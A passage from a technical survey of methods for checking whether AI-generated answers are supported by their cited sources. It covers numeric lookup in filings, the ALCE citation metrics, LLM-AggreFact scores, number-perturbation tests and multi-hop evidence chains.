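A programmer who had not seen the original code wrote a second version from the written rules, and it gave the same result as the original on 443 of 444 sampled answers. This guards against a problem that *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes in tests of coding agents. When the same program produces the reference answers and checks them, the answers always pass, so a mistake about meaning can go unnoticed. But both of NumTrace's programs follow the same rules, so their matching results do not show that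 the rules are a correct interpretation of the filings.

Another analyst reviewed an early set of the reference answers and found that 96.1% of 853 entries were fully correct and 99.2% had the correct value. Most of the errors were therefore in what the numbers referred to or in other details, much like the models' errors. Zhu and colleagues corrected the reference answers before the final version.

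### Claims without a score

Pass rates cover only the claims that the scorer could judge. The scorer left 36.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers unscored, compared with 20.8% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra, usually because NumTrace's index had no figure at the cited location. On Form 13F, it scored fewer than half of Claude's numbers.

The models also refused items at different rates, about 17% to 18% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and 3.3% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's pass rates may be lower partly because it attempted items that the others declined. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues do not rank the models.

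A checker's crashes should also be counted separately from its rejections. One of Xin's four checkers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct answers but accepted all the others. Counting the crashes as rejections would suggest that its comparison rules were too strict, when the fault was in reading the input.

### What finding the number in the source can certify

A figure that passes the value check has digits that appear at the cited place, apart from rare scorer errors. This rules out an invented or miscopied number, but current models make few of those mistakes when they have the document. By the scorer's count, 18% to 37% of the Form 13F figures that passed the value check failed on binding, depending on the model. For group totals, the share was about 60%. A check mark based on the value alone would give readers false confidence in these figures.

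The check catches far fewer wrong answers if it searches a whole document instead of the cited place. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) reports a test on 2,400 answers about company filings. A source check caught 57.4% of the wrong answers when it searched a restricted part of the filing, and 3.6% when it searched all of it. A likely reason is that a long filing contains so many numbers that a wrong answer will often match one of them.

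A model can give the correct final value without using the right evidence. NumTrace's scorer found 37 cases in which a right number in the wrong account also matched the reference answer, most often because the source was from the wrong year. One model, asked about an Apple pay plan in fiscal 2022, cited the 50% limit from the company's 2024 filing, and the limit happened to be the same in both years. By contrast, a model asked about Coca-Cola relied on an outdated plan document and gave a limit of 100%, when the correct figure was 95%.

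Code that compares referents as well as values would reject the 256 shares if it detected that the claim was about a group and the source about one firm. To certify the total of 2,854,645, it would also need a rule for who belongs to the group and evidence that no member's report is missing. Zhu and colleagues propose that a future system release a number only after establishing its referent from XBRL data and filing rules, without being given the correct answer in advance.

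## ALCE and LLM-AggreFact: testing whether a cited passage entails a claim

Most claims in an AI answer contain no figure to look up or recalculate. To decide whether "most patients who left the trial blamed travel" follows from a cited passage, a checker has to compare the meaning of the claim with that of the passage. Models still add unsupported details when they are given the source. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that, on the company Vectara's leaderboard for document summaries, the latest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026.

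### From language inference to citation scores

Researchers have long studied this comparison as natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. For example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is playing an instrument" and contradicts "Nobody is playing music". The same premise neither entails nor contradicts "The man is a professional".

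To check an answer, a developer uses the cited passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. This approximates Rashkin and colleagues' attribution standard, under which a claim passes if a listener would agree that it is true "according to" the source. Most checkers label a claim only as supported or unsupported.

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark based on this idea. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. A system answers each question and cites up to three passages of 100 words for every sentence. TRUE, an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, then predicts whether the passages entail the sentence.

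### Recall and precision for one sentence

Suppose a sentence s cites a set of passages C. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if TRUE finds that the text P entails s, and 0 otherwise. ALCE defines two scores:

- **Citation recall** is 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1, with all the passages in C joined together. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Citation precision** is scored for each passage c. A passage is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, which means that it cannot support the sentence alone and the other passages can do so without it. Precision is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

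ALCE averages recall over the sentences of an answer and precision over its citations.

For example, an answer says, "The trial enrolled 412 patients, and most of those who withdrew cited travel." It cites three passages:

- A: "The trial enrolled 412 patients."
- B: "Most of the patients who withdrew from the trial cited travel."
- C: "The trial ran in three cities."

Together the passages entail the sentence, so recall is 1. Precision depends on two tests for each passage:

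| Passage | Entails the sentence alone | Other two entail the sentence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 1 |
| B | No | No | 1 |
| C | No | Yes | 0 |

The average precision is 2/3, which correctly reflects one useless citation.

If C instead reads "In all, 412 patients joined the trial," precision falls to 1/3. A counts as irrelevant because B and C entail the sentence without it, and C counts as irrelevant because A and B also entail the sentence. Yet deleting both A and C would leave the enrolment figure unsupported.

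Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalises partial support of this kind. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case where one passage supported a whole sentence and another supported half of it, and ALCE marked the second as redundant. When two passages each support the whole sentence, ALCE accepts both, because Gao and colleagues wanted to let writers cite several sources for an important claim.

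Splitting the sentence into atomic claims avoids most of these problems. A and the new C would each fully support the claim about enrolment, and B would support the one about travel. Splitting also helps when one detail is wrong. If the original sentence had added that the patients withdrew "within six weeks", its recall would be 0, and so would the precision of every citation, including those that support the rest of the sentence.

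### How well ALCE matched human judges

Gao and colleagues compared TRUE with paid annotators on answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna, an early open model. TRUE's judgements matched the annotators' 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. The annotators had accepted about a third of the citations that TRUE marked as irrelevant. These results are now mainly of historical interest because both the checker and the answers come from 2023.

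The researchers also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one dataset, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 percentage points (from 75.3% to 83.9%), but recall as judged by annotators rose by only 4.6 points (from 74.7% to 79.3%). The sample was small, but the difference suggests that some answers were chosen because of the checker's mistakes. A developer who uses one checker to select or train answers should therefore measure the result with another.

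An answer can also get a high citation score without being useful. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the first two sentences of the top search result and cited it. The system scored 98.7% on both citation recall and citation precision, but gave less than half as many of the correct answers as ChatGPT.

### How a checker handles long documents

ALCE's short passages usually fit within an NLI model's input limit, but whole documents often don't, so checkers split them into chunks. *ALiiCE* notes that even passages can exceed the limit when they are joined together, and the model then loses part of the evidence.

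Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues (2024), in *Provenance*, describe a typical small checker, with about 300 million parameters:

1. A first model scores each chunk for its relevance to the user's question.
2. Code keeps the most relevant chunks, three or four on average.
3. Code combines the question and the answer into a full statement, since an answer such as "Paris" is not a claim by itself.
4. A second model scores how well each chunk supports the statement.
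5. Code combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold.

For the last step, many checkers take the maximum. If the chunks are E₁ to Eₖ and the claim is c, the combined score is

max[s(E₁, c), …, s(Eₖ, c)]

and the claim passes if this reaches the threshold θ. The maximum makes sense when one good passage is enough, but it fails when the support is split. Suppose one chunk ends with "The Leeds trial began in March" and the next begins with "It enrolled 412 patients." The claim is that the Leeds trial enrolled 412 patients. A checker might give these scores, which are invented:

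| Premise | Score |
|---|---|
| First chunk | 0.10 |
| Second chunk | 0.35 |
| Both chunks joined | 0.96 |

The maximum score of 0.35 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the checker wrongly rejects the claim. Overlapping chunks would fix this case, but not one in which the two facts are pages apart. Splitting the claim wouldn't help, because it is already atomic. The checker has to find both chunks and score them together. Conclusions drawn from several passages, the subject of GenProve and SAFE, present the same basic difficulty.

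Sankararaman and colleagues nevertheless found that the maximum worked best on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the maximum scored 0.81, compared with 0.23 for the minimum and 0.25 for a weighted average. One passage often contains the short final answer, so many answers probably received a high maximum score without the facts that connect them to the question being checked.

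Taking the maximum also gives a false claim more chances to pass. If a checker wrongly accepts a claim against 2% of irrelevant chunks, and its errors are independent, it would make at least one false accept in 64% of 50-chunk documents (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Errors within one document are correlated, so the real rate would be lower. This is another reason to check a claim only against the spans bound to it.

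The threshold affects the results as much as the chunking does. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, used the maximum method to score cited reports written by a small model. In one setting, the checker marked 67% of claims as supported at a threshold of 0.3, 58% at 0.5 and 49% at 0.7. Chaganti then ran a second checker on all 9,226 claims in the study. The two checkers marked 51% and 52% of claims as supported, but disagreed on a quarter of the individual claims. A system's overall support rate can therefore look reliable even when many of the individual verdicts are unreliable.

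### MiniCheck's synthetic training data

Older NLI datasets mostly pair short sentences and contain few of the errors that language models make. Human labels for long documents are expensive, so *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) used GPT-4 to generate training examples with realistic, hard-to-spot errors. Training on these examples teaches a small model to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. The best MiniCheck model had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost.

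A later MiniCheck model has 7 billion parameters. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was trained on 21,000 synthetic examples and 14,000 examples from ANLI, an NLI dataset designed to be difficult for models.

Seo and colleagues generated their own synthetic data for claims that need several documents. In their example, a language model reads an article about computers and extracts the fact that computers can execute programs. It then asks what a program is and answers from a second article. After several steps, it writes a statement that draws on the collected facts. To make an unsupported example, it changes a detail or removes some of the supporting documents. The procedure determines the label, so nobody has to read the documents to assign it, but the label will be wrong if a remaining document contains the missing fact.

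Adding 25,200 of these examples to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter checker helped most on complex claims. Its macro F1 score rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover, where claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, which includes claims about financial tables. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

### LLM-AggreFact and its scores in 2026

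Tang and colleagues also collected existing human-labelled datasets into a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, now the standard test for entailment checkers. Its 11 datasets include summaries of news and meetings, answers from search engines and claims from Wikipedia. Each example consists of a document, a claim and a label, either "supported" or "unsupported".

LLM-AggreFact uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on the 11 datasets. RAGTruth has 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims and WiCE has 358, so one WiCE claim affects the overall score about 46 times as much as one RAGTruth claim.

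Hobbs and Hinson list the leading scores as of 15 November 2026 alongside their own system, GauntletScore, which combines the verdicts of three models:

| System | Average | AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | RAGTruth (text based on retrieved documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 87.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 90.5 |
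| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 89.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 87.0 |

The four systems below GauntletScore are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and don't generate text. GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max are effectively tied, but GauntletScore's position is due to its score on AggreFact-CNN. On the other ten datasets, it averages 79.8, compared with 80.6 for nimble-v4-max.

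Scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen slowly. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports 77.4 for MiniCheck-7B and 77.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The paper's own checker, also called ThinknCheck, has only 1 billion parameters and reached 78.1 by writing a short explanation before its verdict. Its training examples came from the benchmark's development split, which draws on the same datasets as the test, so the score is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar text.

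A version of ThinknCheck trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5, and Rao and colleagues conclude that the explanations are essential. This is doubtful as a general rule, because the first MiniCheck model was even smaller and matched GPT-4 without writing explanations. The verdict-only version of ThinknCheck may have trained badly.

### What the benchmark makes checkers do

A checker can score well on LLM-AggreFact and still fail on simple inferences. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give an example where the document lists water's boiling point as 212°F and the claim lists it as 100°C. MiniCheck-7B rejected the claim, although the two temperatures are equal.

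To find out what kinds of reasoning the benchmark requires, they had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on about 30,400 claims from the development split. They kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdicts matched the human labels, reviewed a sample of 1,000 and identified six patterns:

- finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim
- drawing out something the document only implies
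- noticing that the document lacks the information
- combining several pieces of information
- noticing that the claim is broader or narrower than the document
- checking a sequence of steps

Direct matching was by far the most common. Checking a sequence of steps was the rarest, making up about 0.9% of cases in RAGTruth, where it appeared most often. The datasets differ widely. About half the claims in AggreFact-CNN required combining information, while more than 70% of those in FactCheck-GPT involved noticing that something was missing. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a high score mostly reflects the ability to find and match a relevant passage.

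The conclusion is plausible, but the exact share of direct matching is unclear. The published count of 27,988 exceeds the number of explanations, so either some explanations count more than once or the total includes discarded ones. The filtering probably also made the benchmark look easier than it is, because it removed about 21% of the claims when GPT-4o-mini disagreed with their labels, and these would include many of the hardest ones.

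To test calculation directly, Rao and colleagues created GSMClaims from a well-known set of school maths problems. Each problem becomes a document with two claims, one with the right answer and one with a plausible wrong answer. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so the claim that she makes $18 a day is correct. ThinknCheck was right on 52.2% of the 2,634 claims and MiniCheck-7B on 51.3%, where guessing would score 50%. A version of ThinknCheck with extra scientific and mathematical training reached 61.0%.

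These results apply to small checkers. Current frontier models solve much harder problems.

MiniCheck's result may also be unreliable. In the same study, it scored exactly 50.0% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, which is the score a checker would get by giving every claim the same verdict. Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 89.8 for the same model on 89 SciFact claims with corrected labels. Different samples and measures are unlikely to explain so large a gap. If Rao and colleagues ran MiniCheck incorrectly on SciFact, they may have done the same on GSMClaims.

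### Small changes that reverse the meaning

Entailment checkers work best when a claim restates or summarises one passage, and are less reliable when it reuses the passage's words but changes an important detail. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) sorts such errors into six types: exaggerated numbers, reversed negation, widened scope, shifted time, swapped names and fabrication. A common kind of fabrication is adding a cause that the passage doesn't give.

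Suppose the source reads, "In 2024, 103 adults withdrew from the Leeds trial, most of them citing travel, and none reported side effects."

| Error | Unsupported claim | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 130 adults withdrew from the Leeds trial in 2024 | Lookup |
| Date | 103 adults withdrew from the Leeds trial in 2023 | Comparison of date intervals |
| Name | 103 adults withdrew from the Leicester trial in 2024 | Comparison of names, then entailment |
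| Negation | Some adults who withdrew reported side effects | Entailment |
| Scope | Patients who withdraw from trials mostly cite travel | Entailment |
| Added cause | The clinic's remote location led most of them to withdraw | Entailment |

The last claim is particularly hard because it is a sensible explanation for the travel problem, but the passage does not give the clinic's location.

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 1-billion-parameter checker and examined its mistakes. On LLM-AggreFact, the most common mistake was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document, which happened with 5.3% of all claims. On SciFact, excessive caution caused 41.4% of the errors, and confusion over negation or time caused another 32.8%. A developer cannot tell from a checker's average score alone which of these problems it will have on a new kind of document.

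Retraining a checker on the types of error it handles worst can weaken it elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues did this repeatedly, and in the final round the checker's score was 14.9 points higher than at the start on one benchmark and 12.4 points lower on another.

### Changed numbers

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested number errors more systematically. They took 260 true claims from fact-checking websites, along with the evidence for each, and altered the numbers in the claims in six ways. The table shows how often three models rejected the altered claims when the prompt contained no examples.

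| Alteration | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approximation | 1,025 dollars → about 1,200 dollars | 93.5% | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| Wrong range | 25% → between 30% and 40% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Random replacement | 100,000 → 423,823 | 89.2% | 96.7% | 91.1% |
| Wrong number in words | 12 → fifteen | 86.4% | 83.6% | 68.5% |
| Negative sign | 4% → −4% | 33.3% | 54.9% | 62.7% |
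| Hidden digits | 100,000 → ####### | 19.7% | 25.8% | 10.8% |

The last two rows are less informative than the others, although their results look alarming. A claim with its digits hidden is incomplete rather than false, so a checker should abstain if it can. The models often treated the negative signs as typing errors, and only 51 claims contained a percentage that the researchers could make negative.

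The other rows are more worrying because GPT-5 accepted about one in nine randomly replaced numbers and one in seven wrong numbers written in words, even though the evidence contained the right figure.

A model can catch more wrong numbers simply by rejecting more claims. Aarnes and Setty also rewrote true claims with correct ranges, such as "between 20% and 30%" for 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 43.9% of these, compared with 82.7% of the original claims, so its good results on wrong ranges come partly from a tendency to reject ranges in general. GPT-5 accepted 73.4% of the correct ranges and 76.2% of the original claims.

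Adding examples to the prompt had a similar effect. With one example of each kind of altered claim, the version of Gemini that reasons before answering rejected 88.2% of the wrongly negative numbers, up from 58.8%. But it accepted only 63.1% of the unaltered true claims, down from 71.5%. Comparing the numbers in code largely avoids this trade-off.

### Claims on which careful readers disagree

Some apparent errors by checkers are errors in the labels. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets, and had four language models judge them. They then used three more model judges to select the cases in which a model disagreed with the human label but gave a complete and coherent argument. Annotators reviewed the 344 examples that remained:

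| Annotators' finding | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

So when a model produced a strong argument against a label, it was clearly wrong only about a fifth of the time. The annotators also found the task difficult. They spent about four minutes on each example, and pairs of annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples.

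The ambiguity arose most often because the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname when the claim used a full name. In other cases, a phrase had two meanings or the number of decimals mattered. Background knowledge caused about a fifth of the disputes. One news article, for example, called Manchester United the "Red Devils" without explaining the nickname. A strict reader would reject the claim, but a football fan would accept it without noticing the gap.

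Cleaning the data changed the ranking of nine checkers. MiniCheck-7B fell from second place to fifth, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The method probably favours large models somewhat, because annotators reviewed only the labels that such models had disputed. If all four models agreed with a wrong label, nobody corrected it. Seo and colleagues also warn that their error rates apply to their filtered sample rather than to the full datasets.

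AggreFact-CNN, where GauntletScore did so well, changed the most. In the sample, claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, while those labelled supported rose from 47 to 62. At least about 15 of the original "unsupported" labels must therefore have been wrong. Those errors alone would have lowered a perfect checker's balanced accuracy on the original labels by about 16 points. GauntletScore's lead on this dataset could reflect better checking or a closer match with the original annotators' habits.

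Developers can reduce such disputes by writing down what a checker may assume. For instance, the rules could allow common nicknames and unit conversions, but not a cause that the passage doesn't mention. If a claim is still ambiguous, it is more honest for the checker to abstain than to give a confident verdict.

### Large general models as checkers

A large general model is a good candidate for the checker because it has more background knowledge than a small classifier, can reason in several steps and can follow written rules about what counts as support. Seo and colleagues found that o1 performed best on their cleaned data when the prompt included nine worked examples, with a macro F1 of 88.7 compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck-7B. The gap was widest on the complex claims in CoverBench, where o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3.

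*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found a smaller advantage on LLM-AggreFact. It tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, one of the decision models near the top of the leaderboard, on the same 495 claims, 45 from each of the 11 datasets.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
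| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |

Astra at low effort cost 187 times as much as Jev and was no more accurate overall, within a wide margin of error. But Astra accepted fewer of the 198 unsupported claims, 28 compared with Jev's 46. The published counts also imply that it rejected 25 more of the 297 supported claims than Jev. Astra is therefore the better choice if a false statement would do serious harm, and Jev is better if people have to review every rejected claim.

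The experiment did not test Astra at its best. The prompt was to answer without showing any reasoning, and at low effort Astra used no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. Do Rosario and Atef did not try asking it to reason, and they included no worked examples like those that helped o1.

Hobbs and Hinson obtained a similar result with an unnamed frontier model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the model scored 79.6% alone, and the full GauntletScore system, which adds two decision models, scored 80.0%. The difference was not statistically significant. The frontier model was again the strictest of the three. The two decision models each accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones.

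Those rates would produce many false alarms in ordinary use, where most claims are supported. If 50 claims in 1,000 were unsupported, a checker with these rates would catch about 34 of them, miss 16 and reject about 105 supported claims. Three-quarters of its alarms would be false, although some of the disputed claims would turn out to be mislabeled.

Neither study shows that large and small models are equally good at checking. Many claims in LLM-AggreFact need only one matching passage, and errors in its labels limit every checker's score. Its results could therefore hide an advantage of large models on claims that need calculation or several documents, where o1 did much better than MiniCheck.

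It is cheaper to use the small model first and send only uncertain claims to the large one. Do Rosario and Atef tried this and reached 74.1% balanced accuracy at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, about a third of the cost of using Astra for everything. But the combination accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, which made it a weaker safeguard than Astra alone. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well, so Jev's confidence did little to help identify its mistakes.

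Sorting claims by type might work better. Code could check numbers and quotations, a small model could check paraphrases of a single passage, and a large model could check claims about scope or cause and claims that combine several passages. Neither group tested this, and the sorting step would have to recognise difficult claims before they are checked.

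## GenProve and SAFE: conclusions drawn from several passages

Suppose a user asks which film's director died first, *Her Honor, the Governor* or *Un'estate ai Caraibi*. One passage names Chester Withey as the director of the first film, and another names Carlo Vanzina as the director of the second. Two more passages give their dates of death, 1939 for Withey and 2018 for Vanzina. The answer is *Her Honor, the Governor*, but no single passage entails it. A checker that scores the answer against one passage at a time should therefore reject it, even though every fact behind it has a source.

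A multi-hop claim joins facts from two or more passages, and it gets harder to check as the number of facts grows. In *ReflectFact*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a checker built on GPT-4o-mini and gave it all the evidence it needed. Its macro F1 score was 83.3 on two-hop claims, 76.9 on three-hop and 73.7 on four-hop. Current models would probably do better at every length.

### Quotation, compression and inference

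A checker can prepare for these claims if the answer records how it uses each source. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to do this. After each sentence, the model lists the source sentences it used and labels each one with a relation:

- **Quotation:** the answer copies the source's wording, with small grammatical changes at most.
- **Compression:** the answer shortens what one or more source sentences state.
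- **Inference:** the answer draws a conclusion that the sources support but do not state.

The label could tell a system which check to use. For an inference, the checker has to read all the cited sentences together.

Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o propose labels for the sentences of existing long answers to create training data. Three annotators removed malformed examples, and three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and whether the relation between them was right. The average answer has about four labelled sentences and 7.6 links to sources. The experts accepted some common-sense conclusions that go beyond the evidence without contradicting it, so a strict entailment checker would reject some of the inferences in the data.

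Wei and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate these answers, then used reinforcement learning. The reward depended on how closely the wording matched the reference answer and how many of the reference links the model reproduced. It did not depend on whether the cited sentences entailed the claim. If the reference cites sentences 3 and 7 and the model cites 3 and 8, the model gets half marks for its links, even if sentence 8 states the same fact as sentence 7.

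Three experts scored the links for 200 questions on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| GPT-5 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that models handle quotation well but struggle with inference. Inference is plausibly harder for them, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. When the reference contained an inference, a model that never used that label scored zero on inference, even if it cited exactly the right sentences and labelled the relation "compression" instead. The untrained models had little help with the labels because the worked answer in their prompt contained no inference.

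GenProve was good at finding the right document. Its F1 score was 92.4 when only the document had to match, but 51.2 when the sentence and relation also had to match.

### Finding passages that are enough together

If an answer lists only some of its sources, or none, the checker has to search for a sufficient set of passages. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a study of evidence for checking short videos, calls evidence sufficient if a rational fact-checker could confidently reach a verdict "based solely on this evidence". A sufficient set is minimal if removing any passage makes it insufficient. The film answer has a minimal set of four passages.

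Thirty retrieved passages form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples, 27,405 sets of four, and more than a billion sets of all sizes. Testing every set would be slow, and each test gives a false claim another chance to pass. At a false-accept rate of 2%, about 81 of the triples would pass on average, even if none of them supported the claim.

Under strict entailment, if four of 30 passages entail a claim, all 30 together do too, which makes the search much shorter. The checker can test all 30 together and, if they pass, remove each passage in turn, restoring it only if the rest no longer entail the claim. This takes 31 tests. *MiniVer-V* includes methods of this kind, which add evidence greedily and then prune it.

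The resulting set is minimal but not always the smallest possible. If one passage states the conclusion and two others imply it together, a checker that removes the single passage first keeps the pair. Real checkers are also less consistent than strict entailment, and may miss support among 30 passages that they would find among four.

The shortcut fails for conclusions that more evidence could weaken. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of a claim that a restaurant's food is poor according to customer reviews. One review calls the food "horrible" and another criticises the broth, so together they seem to support the claim, but twenty glowing reviews would undermine it. Evergreen and ClaimDB deal with claims like this one, which are about a whole collection.

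Searches for the passages to be tested often depend on the results of earlier searches. *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (2025) describes a procedure in which each query uses the claim and the evidence found so far. A search engine can look for Withey's date of death only after a passage has named him, and if the name is wrong, every later query will be about the wrong person.

A single low-ranked passage can also delay the whole check. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) measures how far down a ranked list a reader has to go to collect a sufficient set. If three of the film passages are at the top and the fourth is 25th, the reader has to go down to the 25th passage.

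### Premises that no passage states

The film answer also depends on the premise that the Chester Withey who directed the film is the Chester "Chet" Withey who died in 1939. A bridging premise like this connects two passages but appears in neither, and readers supply most such premises without noticing.

Benchmark writers can miss these errors too. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) examined questions whose reference answers are supposed to follow from the passages provided. One question asks where the painter of an allegory about Isabella d'Este died, and the reference answer is Mantua. The passages credit the painting to Lorenzo Costa the Elder, but the one that mentions Mantua is about Lorenzo Costa the Younger. Both passages may be accurate, but the answer follows only if the two painters are the same person.

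Another question asks which film won Lauren Bacall's husband his only Oscar. The passages state that Humphrey Bogart won one Oscar, for *The African Queen*, and that he and Bacall starred in a radio series. They do not mention that the two were married, so the evidence for the answer is incomplete, even though the answer is true.

A comparison of figures from two passages also depends on a bridging premise, namely that both figures cover the same period.

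One way to handle a doubtful bridging premise is to try each possibility. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for personal assistants that search a user's messages and bank records. For example, a transfer with the memo "mom living expenses" might have gone to the user's mother or mother-in-law. The assistant would work out the answer for each woman, reply if the two answers agree, and otherwise ask the user which one they meant. Each ambiguous name multiplies the number of answers to work out, so three names with two candidates each would need eight. Cheng and colleagues allow only two ambiguous names per question.

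### Links that disappear when a claim is split

Splitting a sentence into atomic claims can remove what the sentence was mainly asserting.

| Sentence | Facts a splitter might keep | Link it might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals rose because the clinic moved | Withdrawals rose; the clinic moved | The move caused the rise |
| Enrolment rose despite the new fee | Enrolment rose; there was a new fee | The fee was a reason to expect lower enrolment |
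| Leeds enrolled more patients than York | Leeds enrolled patients; York enrolled patients | Leeds had the higher number |

In each row, the separate facts could all pass even though the original sentence was unsupported. The splitter should therefore keep the link as a separate claim, tied to all the relevant spans. Code can check the third link by comparing two numbers, but the first needs a passage that states the cause. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a source describes continuous rain forcing a dam to discharge water, so an answer can say that the dam releases water "because of heavy rain". If the source reported only the rain and the discharge, it would not support "because".

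Replacing a description with a name can cause a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a claim about "a 2017 American black comedy crime film". An AI agent correctly identified the film as *War Dogs* and replaced the description with the title. The film did not come out in 2017, but the replacement removed the false date before it could be checked.

To catch such mistakes, ReflectFact re-examines the result of each reasoning step in light of the overall fact-checking task. Without this check, its macro F1 score on four-hop claims fell from 73.7 to 70.0. But 33 of the 40 errors that Zhao and colleagues analysed arose while the system was splitting the claim into questions and answering them. Most of those were invented facts, although the researchers acknowledge that splitting also ignores longer dependencies in the text.

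### How doubt accumulates

The film answer depends on at least five premises: who directed each of the two films, when each director died, and the assumption that the names refer to the same people in each pair of passages. Suppose a checker gives each premise a 95% probability of being true. Each then has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one of the five is false can be as high as 25%, and the conclusion may be only 75% likely to be true.

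For premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ that together entail a conclusion c, the general rule is

P(c) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The chance that all five premises are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, if they are independent, and 95% if they are all true or all false together. To guarantee 95% certainty in the conclusion however the premises depend on each other, the checker would need to be 99% certain of each one.

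A system that accepts each step that scores above 0.95 can approve a conclusion that has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. The risk grows with the length of the chain, which a checker will underestimate if it overlooks the bridging premises. The scores may also be poor estimates of probability.

The rule gives a minimum, and the conclusion can be more reliable than that. Even if Withey's date of death were wrong by ten years, he would still have died long before Vanzina. A checker can take this into account if it reads the passages together, but not if it multiplies the scores of separate steps.

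### Evidence closure

Cheng and colleagues propose a rule for finished answers that they call evidence closure. Every factual claim must cite at least one span from an original record, and the cited spans must jointly entail the claim. An answer cannot cite intermediate conclusions. If an assistant has stored the note "Withey directed *Her Honor, the Governor* and died in 1939", it may use the note to guide its search, but it must cite the two passages that support the note. Otherwise a mistaken note would look as reliable as a correct one.

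They also define citation coverage, the fraction of factual claims that have at least one citation. Closure requires a coverage of 1, but that is not enough. For example, if an answer makes ten claims and each has an irrelevant citation, its coverage is 1 even though none of the citations support the claims.

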